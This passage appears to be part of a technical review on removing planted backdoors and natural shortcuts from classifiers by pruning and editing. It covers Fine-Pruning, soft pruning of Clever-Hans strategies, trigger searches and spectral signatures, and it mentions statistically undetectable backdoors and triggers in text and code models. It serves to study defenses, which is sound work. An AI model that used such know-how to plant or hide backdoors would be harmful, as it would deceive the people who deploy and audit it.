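| TrojAI round 2, image-filter triggers | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 of 276 | 32 of 552 |
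| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 17 |

This is good evidence that planted and natural triggers usually work through different units, at least in these networks. Measuring the distance between activations worked less well. It left 93 false alarms on the polygon networks and missed more of the real backdoors.

But the test also cleared 56 networks that did have polygon backdoors, which ABS had detected. Some of those triggers may have been entangled with the features that separate the two classes. ABS may also have reconstructed the trigger badly, or the mask search may have found the wrong units.

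The test is less useful for finding natural shortcuts, because it doesn't separate incidental features from class features. $M_1$ contains whatever distinguishes the two classes in the defender's images. If nearly all her waterbirds are on water, $M_1$ will probably contain the water detectors, and the test will then classify a pasted patch of water as natural. That classification would be correct, since nobody planted the trigger, but a defender who therefore didn't remove it would keep the shortcut.

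She could perhaps adapt the test by computing $M_1$ from waterbirds and landbirds that are all on land. The background would no longer distinguish the classes, so the water detectors should drop out of $M_1$. A patch of water would then affect the prediction through units outside the mask, as a planted trigger does. However, she has fewer images of waterbirds on land than of any other group, and Liu and colleagues didn't test this adaptation.

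### Searching ordinary networks

Tao and colleagues searched more widely for natural backdoors. For each of 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the literature, they checked whether normally trained networks already had a similar trigger. They downloaded 20 ImageNet networks, 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 14 language networks, and used optimization to look for triggers that changed the network's answer and were no larger than the planted kind.

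The researchers found 315 unplanted backdoors, with at least one in every network they tested. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 of them, all patches. A patch covering 0.9% of the image caused one ImageNet network to assign 93.8% of 50,000 validation photographs to the target class. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the best patches succeeded 88.3% of the time on average. Triggers that slightly warp the image succeeded only 31.5% of the time. The researchers say this is because such distortions don't occur in the real world.

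Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's answer for 90% of test reviews in two collections. One of the collections is named after the website Rotten Tomatoes, so the word may be an incidental feature of that data.

The 2022 version also included two networks that analyze program code. One compares compiled programs, and the other predicts function names. Adding five instructions misled them more than 80% of the time. *Securing Code Understanding* treats this kind of weakness as shortcut learning.

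*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the version Tao, Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, argues that the main cause is the training data. The researchers searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five networks with other designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. In another test, they trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the data. Patches found on one network succeeded between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time on the others, although any two selections would have shared most of their images.

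Some such triggers don't correspond to anything in the data that a person could name. Triggers that Tao and colleagues found on a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on a vision transformer. A trigger found on the transformer showed features of the target class and succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet-50. Some of the 315 triggers may therefore be noise that happens to fool a particular kind of network, rather than incidental features or class features.

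In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) avoid this problem by starting from the data. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. When they added the patterns to images, the networks' answers changed in predictable ways. The patterns had more targeted effects than ordinary image corruption and worked across different network designs.

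This is stronger evidence that ordinary datasets contain triggers, because nobody had to search a network for its weak points first. But it doesn't establish that the patterns are shortcuts, since a pattern can be strongly linked to a label either because of an accident in how people collected the photographs or because it is part of the object.

### What survives pruning and retraining

Tao and colleagues also applied Fine-Pruning to normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, keeping accuracy loss below 2%, and then searched for triggers again. Patch triggers worked as well as before, while triggers that alter an image's style worked slightly less well. They report similar results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning but give no figures.

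The dormancy rule should fail in this way if the triggers use ordinary features, since the units that detect those features are active on clean images. However, this test was harder than the usual one for planted backdoors because the search could find a new trigger for each pruned network. Zhu and colleagues' search for altered triggers had the same problem, since it usually succeeded even on clean CIFAR-10 networks. Pruning may have deleted some of the units behind the original triggers, and the search may then have found other triggers. Testing the original triggers on the pruned networks would have helped settle this.

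Retraining was more effective. Tao and colleagues generated patch triggers during training and taught a network to give the correct answer when they were present. The patches' success rate fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The success rate of a related trigger, which moves and changes from image to image, fell from 75.4% to 11.5%.

One trigger in the experiment replaces half of the image with material from another class, and it still succeeded 100% of the time after retraining. Tao and colleagues suggest that this trigger doesn't rely on the low-level patterns that retraining removes. "Airplane" is also a reasonable answer when half of the image shows an airplane, and a network that ignored that half would probably be worse at recognizing partly hidden airplanes.

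### Why the data can't identify a trigger

All these methods examine a trained network. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even a defender with access to the training data cannot identify the poisoned examples without further assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made a network trained on these photographs more likely to classify it as a cat. The researchers planted this backdoor, but a collection of cat photographs could easily contain hats without any attacker.

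Two image datasets could be identical even though an attacker added the hats in one and the cats' owners did in the other. A method that examines only the data must give the same answer for both about whether the hats were planted, so it is wrong about one of them, however much data or computation it uses.

Every working defense must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by their assumptions:

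- Some assume that poisoned examples produce unusual activations inside the network. An attacker who knows this can make the activations look normal.
- Others assume something about the trigger, for instance that it is small, which a hat need not be.
- A few assume that learning from poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Correctly labeled poisoned examples can violate this.
- The rest assume that common features are enough to classify the clean data well. Real datasets often contain important features that occur in only a few examples.

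Pruning rules, including the dormancy rule, also depend on assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that access to all the weights isn't always enough to detect a backdoor, because a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that leave the network statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

Defenses do badly in practice when the trigger is an everyday object. In experiments from 2022, researchers searched existing photo collections for objects that could serve as triggers and relabeled some of the pictures containing them. The objects were natural, but the relabeling made these planted backdoors. Four defenses scored 16%, 9.7%, 65.0% and 4.0% against them. All four try to detect backdoors without pruning anything, so these scores are no evidence about whether pruning would have worked.

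Someone who wants to remove a natural shortcut needs to know whether the feature is a valid reason for the label, not whether an attacker was involved. The same argument applies to validity. If every cat in a dataset wears a hat, nothing in the data shows whether the hat is part of what makes it a cat. People can rule that out from what they know about cats and hats, but somebody has to supply that knowledge, either by naming the shortcut or by collecting examples without it.

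### The strongest feature in the dataset

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more example that contains it changes the network a lot.

To define this, they let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the network favors the example's label. The feature's strength is then

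$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They illustrated the definition on CIFAR-10 by adding a small red square to 1% of the training images and relabeling them. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of images with the square varied from network to network. Comparing these networks shows how the margin grows as $k$ increases. Their defense uses an approximation that takes less compute to find the training examples with the strongest feature, then removes those examples. They report that it works against various standard attacks.

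They defend the assumption by pointing out that an attacker wants a strong feature. If some natural feature in the data were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. This argument is sensible in computer security, where the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit.

It works less well for natural shortcuts. Suppose 100 stickered images raise the margin from 0 to 10, and 1,000 pictures of waterbirds on water raise it by the same amount. Each stickered image adds 0.1 on average and each waterbird picture 0.01, so the sticker is ten times as strong per image, but both features end up with the same influence on the network's answers. With about 1,000 such waterbird pictures already in the training set, one more would probably change almost nothing.

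This reasoning fits the examples given by Khaddaj and colleagues. They expect "sky" and "grass" to be weak features and the appearance of a rare dog breed to be a strong one, because accuracy on the breed improves quickly as pictures of it are added. A search for the strongest feature could therefore miss a background that the network relies on and select a rare class feature that the network should keep. It would also find a strongest feature in a dataset with no backdoor or serious shortcut.

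Even if the method did select water, removing those examples from Waterbirds would be drastic. The background could no longer predict the label, because every remaining bird would be on land, but the network would have only 56 waterbirds left to learn from.

The assumption is more likely to hold for rare shortcuts. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* found that networks can learn these from very few examples. Each example must therefore have a large effect, which makes the feature strong by this definition. A hospital token that appears on a few dozen X-rays could be such a feature.

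Rare shortcuts may also be easier to prune, because the units that detect them would be dormant on most images, which the network must already classify without the shortcut. But a feature's strength depends on how training examples change the network's answers, and a strong feature could still share units with valid features. The rare patterns in that study were also artificial marks the researchers added, so they resemble planted triggers more than most natural shortcuts do.

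## The same kind of pruning applied to natural shortcuts

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) presents the closest counterpart of Fine-Pruning for natural shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse in early-1900s Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language. Some researchers use his name for any network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

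Their user, like the customer in Fine-Pruning, receives a finished network from somebody else and has only a small set of clean images, meaning images without the shortcut. She also inspects explanations, maps of how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. If the network uses a copyright tag to recognize horses but none of her horse pictures has a tag, the maps will highlight the horse every time, and she will conclude that the network works properly.

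### Turning down what the clean data don't use

Linhardt and colleagues weaken the connections that her images don't use. In the simplest case, an explanation gives the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ a score of $a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $a_i$ is the first unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $d_j$ measures how strongly the answer depends on unit $j$. They look for new weights that solve

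$$\min_{w} \sum_{ij} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_i w_{ij} d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_{ij} d_j\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over her clean images. The first term penalizes changes to the explanations. The second penalizes every connection for existing, whether or not her images activate it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. If unit $i$ is silent on all her images, the first term is zero and the best weight is zero too.

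Setting the derivative to zero, and assuming that $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, gives a simple answer. Each weight leaving unit $i$ shrinks by the factor

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

Since the factor is the same for all of the unit's outgoing weights, she can leave the weights unchanged and multiply the unit's output by $c_i$. This is soft pruning, and it requires no further training.

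Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$. A bird detector with a mean square activation of 4 keeps 4/4.5, or 89%, of its output, while a watermark detector with a mean square of 0.01 keeps only 2%. But a single unit that responds to both the bird's outline and the watermark, with a mean square of 2 on clean images, keeps 80% of its output, so most of the watermark's signal still passes through.

Like the dormancy rule, soft pruning targets units that are barely active on clean data. Both also depend on the scale of a unit's output, as does ranking by activation difference. If the bird detector's output were ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, its mean square would be 0.04 and soft pruning would keep only 7% of its output.

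The user has to choose $\lambda$ without being able to measure the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues prune later layers more strongly than earlier ones and pick the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 5%. Liu and colleagues use a similar limit when they prune by dormancy.

### Pruning directions instead of units

The rule can remove a shortcut completely only if the shortcut and the valid features use separate units. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also apply it to principal components, which are directions in which a layer's activations vary together. The first component is the direction in which they vary most across the clean images, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For component $k$ with direction $U_k$, the user computes

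$$h_k = U_k^\top (a - \bar{a}), \qquad c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the activations. She multiplies each $h_k$ by $c_k$ and converts the result back into activations.

For example, suppose two units have activations of $(1, 1)$ on half of her images and $(3, 3)$ on the other half. Each has a mean square of 5, so unit pruning with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps 91% of each unit's activation. If a watermark changes the activations by $(1, -1)$, 91% of that change survives.

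Component pruning, by contrast, removes the watermark's signal, even though the watermark uses the same two units as the valid features. The clean images vary along $(1, 1)$, where the mean square is 2, but not along $(1, -1)$, the watermark's direction. Component pruning keeps 80% of the variation in the first direction and none in the second. If the watermark changed the activations by $(1, 1)$ instead, 80% of the change would survive.

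### Results on inserted and existing shortcuts

Linhardt and colleagues tested their method on several datasets, including two where they inserted the shortcut into the training data and others where it was already present.

| Data | Shortcut | Origin | Share of the affected class in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three-pixel mark in the corner of 8s | Inserted | 70% |
| Skin lesions | Colored patch in photographs of moles | Natural | 1.5% |
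| ImageNet, cartons | Watermark and web address | Natural | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, mountain bikes | Gray frame around the picture | Natural | 2.8% |
| Film reviews | A stock sentence in positive reviews | Inserted | 25% |

The two ImageNet networks were standard public downloads, so the researchers had not planted their shortcuts. To measure the shortcuts' effect, however, Linhardt and colleagues pasted the feature onto every test image in every class and compared accuracy with and without it. For the four image tasks, they pruned using 700 clean, correctly classified images per class, repeating images when a class had fewer.

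With the mark on every digit, the original network lost about 30% of its clean accuracy. Pruning units and pruning components both closed this gap almost completely, but lowered clean accuracy by up to 4%. Component pruning at a gentler setting would have removed the shortcut without this loss, but a user without marked digits could not have known this.

No method fully removed the effect of the patches on the skin-lesion network. Component pruning was the only one to raise accuracy on patched images by more than 10 points, and it preserved accuracy on clean images. Retraining all the layers on clean images improved clean accuracy but left accuracy on patched images almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails against backdoors in the same way.

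The networks had to tell cartons apart from crates, envelopes or packets. Component pruning gave the most robust results overall, though retraining did better on cartons and envelopes. For mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy on framed pictures. The frame had only a small effect to begin with, so the repair may have done more harm than good.

The choice of layers may explain part of this pattern. Images with and without the shortcut differed most clearly in the early layers for skin lesions and mountain bikes, but just before the last layer for digits. The method prunes late layers hardest, which suits the digits better than the other two tasks. Fine-Pruning might do worse on the early-layer shortcuts, since it prunes only the last convolutional layer.

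The film-review experiment used a small language model and component pruning. Linhardt and colleagues added "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Pruning with 2,000 clean reviews raised this accuracy to 88.8% and lowered accuracy on reviews without the sentence from 92.4% to 90.1%.

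The model splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine", and it relied mainly on that piece. When Linhardt and colleagues left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the shortcut didn't develop. The shortcut seems to have built on the model's existing association of "fine" with positive sentiment, yet component pruning still removed most of its effect. This suggests that some entangled shortcuts can be removed, although a fixed sentence is more like a planted trigger than a background.

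Using fewer clean examples mainly reduced clean accuracy, because a small sample doesn't contain every useful feature and the rule prunes the components for any that are missing. A larger sample can lead the rule to keep part of the shortcut if it includes something similar. For instance, a clean photograph of printed packaging might activate some of the same components as a watermark, and the rule would then preserve them.

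### How the type of shortcut matters

Linhardt and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with four shortcuts: the corner mark, blur, removal of the digit's lower part, and a color shift. They gave the pruning methods 50 clean images per class. Pruning units worked for the corner mark but lowered accuracy with the other three. Pruning components gave high accuracy with all four.

They suspected that the corner mark affected only a few units, so they measured how concentrated each shortcut's effect was. If $a$ and $a'$ are a layer's activations before and after adding the shortcut, the measure is

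$$\frac{\|a' - a\|_2}{\|a' - a\|_1}$$

The score is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, divided by the sum of their absolute values. A shortcut that changes a single unit scores 1, while one that changes 100 units equally scores 0.1. The corner mark had the highest average score over 100 images of the digit 8.

This fits their explanation, but it comes from only four shortcuts in one small network, whose convolutional layers had 8 and 16 channels. If it holds more widely, unit pruning would probably work poorly on backgrounds. A lake behind a duck covers much of the image and changes its colors and textures, so it probably affects the network more like a color shift than like a three-pixel mark.

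The original digit network performed worst with the corner mark and the missing lower part, both of which affect a specific place in the image. Unit pruning worked against only one of them, so a shortcut's strength doesn't predict whether unit pruning will remove it.

Color shortcuts could also cause problems before pruning begins. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), who include Müller and Montavon, point out that explanation maps can miss a network's sensitivity to color, size or position, and can't highlight something that is absent. The soft-pruning factor depends only on activations, but the user relies on explanations to check that the clean images are safe to use. If the maps miss a color shortcut, the user may accept images that contain it, and pruning will then preserve the units that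 detect it.

Bender and colleagues conclude that methods which use explanations to find and prune shortcuts haven't yet worked as well as hoped. Their alternative generates altered images, has a person or another model check whether the relevant feature has changed, and retrains the network on the corrected examples.

### When the valid feature is hidden

CelebA contains 202,599 portraits of celebrities, labeled with attributes such as hair color. Linhardt and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair, then applied component pruning without targeting any particular shortcut. They used 200 images with blond hair and 200 without, choosing images that the network classified correctly and for which the explanations mostly highlighted the hair.

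The explanations showed that the original network treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair, probably because blond men are rare in the data. After pruning, collars had much less influence. Recall, the share of blond people whom the network identifies as blond, rose substantially for men, people with goatees and people wearing neckties, but barely changed overall.

To check the role of collars, Linhardt and colleagues covered the bottom of each portrait with a picture of a wall. Recall improved for several of the same groups, including men and people wearing neckties, which supports their interpretation. However, higher recall often came with lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the people the network labeled blond were not blond. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the network labeling people in these groups blond more readily.

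Recall fell for people wearing hats and for blurry pictures. Hair is partly hidden or hard to see in these images, so the original network had probably used weaker clues, such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Those clues were useful mainly in images like these, which were unlikely to be among the 400 used for pruning, so the method may have pruned the clues.

Unlike a planted trigger, the shortcut was sometimes the only evidence available. After pruning, the user should expect lower accuracy on images where the valid feature isn't visible, whether or not she should want the network to guess hair color from makeup.

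### Dormancy on biased data

Linhardt and colleagues could collect clean images because most cartons have no watermark and most moles have no colored patch. That isn't possible with Waterbirds, where every photograph contains one of the two background shortcuts. The user would have to create clean images, for example by pasting birds onto a plain background.

If she uses the ordinary training images instead, pruning the most dormant units can remove the wrong ones. Suppose a water detector has an activation of 3 when water is present and 0 otherwise. About 26% of the training images show water, so its mean square activation is about 2.3. Suppose another unit has an activation of 3 on the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0 on all others, which gives a mean square of about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, soft pruning keeps 82% of the water detector's output but only 17% of the other unit's. Fine-Pruning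 would also delete the other unit before the water detector.

The rule then preserves the shortcut and weakens the unit that helps with exceptions. It can preserve a backdoor in the same way when the clean data are contaminated.

Pruning for other purposes has a similar problem. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues that standard pruning methods leave an unavoidable gap in accuracy on new data when the training set contains a strong shortcut. It proposes a method that removes weights serving the shortcut and doesn't require knowing what the bias is. It reports better results than other ways of reducing bias on datasets including CelebA.

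In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), researchers planted features in portraits by turning them gray or adding a small yellow square, mostly in training images with a particular attribute, such as blond hair or a smile. The planted feature made the networks much more biased, whether or not they had been pruned. Pruning to save computation apparently doesn't protect against a shortcut.

### Do a few units serve the exceptions?

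*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for units that matter mainly for the exceptions in Waterbirds. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 normally and found the channels with the largest gradients for each combination of bird and background. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in accuracy on that group's training images.

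Accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points on the two common combinations, but by up to 11.96 points on the two rare ones, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. You et al. conclude that a few channels memorize the rare examples, while the whole network learns the common ones.

They also selected channels by the size of their weights, which gives the same channels for every group. The table shows the results for this selection. Each cell gives the size of the change, but not its direction, in percentage points, first for training accuracy and then for test accuracy.

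| Channels set to zero | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 4.90 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 1.25 | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.57 / 1.51 | 3.07 / 2.48 | 7.15 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.94 / 1.77 | 1.63 / 2.17 | 10.72 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.16 |

The difference between the training and test columns is evidence of memorization. Deleting three channels changed the answers for about six of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set but barely affected accuracy on new waterbirds on land. If these channels had detected something generally useful about waterbirds, test accuracy should have changed too.

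Before pruning, the network classified over 97% of the common training examples correctly, but only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. Many of these rare examples were probably close to the boundary between the two answers, where almost any damage could change the network's answer. That could explain part of the result, and deleting randomly chosen channels would show how much. The low training accuracy also means that the network hadn't memorized the exceptions very thoroughly, unlike the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained, which got all of them right.

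The experiment doesn't directly test the dormancy rule either, because You and colleagues chose channels with large gradients or large weights, not low activations. A channel that is inactive on every image in a group has no gradient there, so the channels chosen by gradient must have been active on at least some of that group's images. They may have been inactive on the common images, as in the invented example, but You and colleagues don't report whether they were.

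The results on CelebA were similar. Setting one to three channels to zero changed training accuracy by 9.2 to 10.2 points for blond men, the smallest group, and by at most 5.3 points for any other group.

There is some evidence that a few units matter more for the exceptions, but little evidence that keeping them would help with new images. Deleting them would probably do limited harm to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it wouldn't remove the shortcut, because the water detectors would still be there.

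You et al. found a better use for pruning. At the start of each round of fine-tuning, they copied the network without its most critical channels, then trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. This makes the full network less likely to rely on a handful of channels for difficult examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% when they chose channels by weight size, and to 77.3% when they chose by gradient.

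The pruned copy is only a training aid, and the final network keeps all its units. The gains depended on the settings. Worst-group accuracy was 55.0% after 10 rounds of fine-tuning, lower than before, and 80.9% after 20. Removing 10% of the channels by gradient instead of 0.01% reduced worst-group accuracy to almost zero. The method still needs images with labeled backgrounds, because You and colleagues chose among versions of the network by their worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

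### Editing a network when the shortcut is known

Someone who knows the shortcut doesn't have to rely on dormancy. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change only one weight per class in a network's last layer. They copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognize the shortcut, such as a water background. Because the earlier layers are the same in both networks, the copy's connections for recognizing water show where the original carries information about water.

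They score each connection by multiplying its total activation on images with the shortcut by its total gradient. They then adjust the score to favor connections that are active for few classes but to which many classes are sensitive. In the original network, they replace the weight $w_j$ of the highest-scoring connection with

$$w_j' = -r\,\frac{\|w\|_2^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j} + (1-r)\,w_j$$

where $w$ contains all the weights for that class and $r$ sets the strength of the edit, from 0 for no change to 1 for a full edit.

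A full edit makes the new boundary between classes perpendicular to the old one. If the weights are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.4)$, editing the first changes it from 0.5 to −2.5, a much larger change than pruning, which would set it to zero. On Waterbirds, however, the best strength was 13, apparently in percent. A strength of $r = 0.13$ would change the example weight from 0.5 to 0.11, which amounts to soft pruning of a single connection.

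The table gives percent accuracy before and after editing. The averages come from adding the reported gap to the worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with different background objects.

| Data | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 → 93.2 | 99.7 → 95.1 |
| CelebA | 48.8 → 84.9 | 95.9 → 90.3 |
| MetaShift | 62.1 → 78.3 | 72.9 → 78.4 |

These results help answer the earlier question of whether the Waterbirds network would still recognize the bird without the background. If changing so few weights can raise worst-group accuracy to 93.2%, the network must already have learned a lot about birds. Hakemi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same in other ordinarily trained networks. One reason may be that researchers using Waterbirds usually start from a network trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on Waterbirds might learn much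 less about birds.

The comparison with other methods somewhat favors Hakemi and colleagues' method. They list it among those that need no group labels, but they tune $r$ using accuracy on the worst group, which requires knowing each image's group. The method also needs many images that show the shortcut. For Waterbirds, they used 16,788 images to train the copy's last layer.

Entanglement limits this method too. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd digits from even ones, then went through the digits one at a time, trying to remove the network's ability to classify each. This mostly worked, but the network still classified many 3s correctly after the edit. They suspect that 3 shares too many of its features with 8 to have a connection of its own.

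Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, remove a direction from a layer's activations instead of editing a weight. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the shortcut. If $v$ is the direction it finds, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the mean activation on clean images, the repaired network replaces the activations $a$ with

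$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. This sets the component along $v$ to its average clean value and leaves all other directions alone. Anders and colleagues state the main assumption openly, which is that the network encodes everything else at right angles to $v$. If the directions for "water" and "waterbird" overlap, the repair removes part of both.

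A user can also look for the shortcut units before pruning. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) scores each unit in a Waterbirds network using the parts of the image that affect the unit and a mask of the bird. Unlike dormancy, this score reflects where a unit gets its information, so it can flag a water detector even if the detector is active in a quarter of the images.

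*NeuroInspect* (2023) tested whether changing the units found by this kind of search reduces errors. The researchers trained networks on five kinds of animals with deliberately arranged shortcuts, then modified the units that seemed responsible. The networks made fewer errors. Each shortcut involved several units.

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), editing a network with only 10 corrected images substantially reduced its dependence on the background in Waterbirds. If others reproduce this result, the shortage of images showing birds on the wrong background may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for someone who already knows the shortcut.

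### Has anyone tested a backdoor pruning defense directly?

No one seems to have published a test of Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning or another backdoor pruning defense on Waterbirds, CelebA or a similar dataset that reports worst-group accuracy. The work of Linhardt and colleagues is the closest substitute for such a test of the dormancy rule, but most of the shortcuts they tested are small marks or fixed additions. The studies that reduced the influence of backgrounds relied on knowing the shortcut or on additional training.

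Anders and colleagues did apply a method for detecting backdoors to data with an ordinary shortcut. The method, called spectral signatures, looks for poisoned training examples within each class. It finds the direction $v$ in which the class's activations vary most and gives each example $x_i$ the score

$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the class's mean activation. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

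Anders and colleagues report that natural shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors. A stop sign mislabeled as a speed limit stands out among real speed limit signs, whereas natural shortcuts mostly appear alongside valid features of the correct class. For the same reason, Anders and colleagues expect natural shortcuts to influence the network less.

On Waterbirds, a search for outliers could even strengthen the shortcut. Most waterbirds are pictured on water, so the 56 on land are the unusual ones. If the defender removed those and retrained the network, every waterbird left in the training data would be on water.
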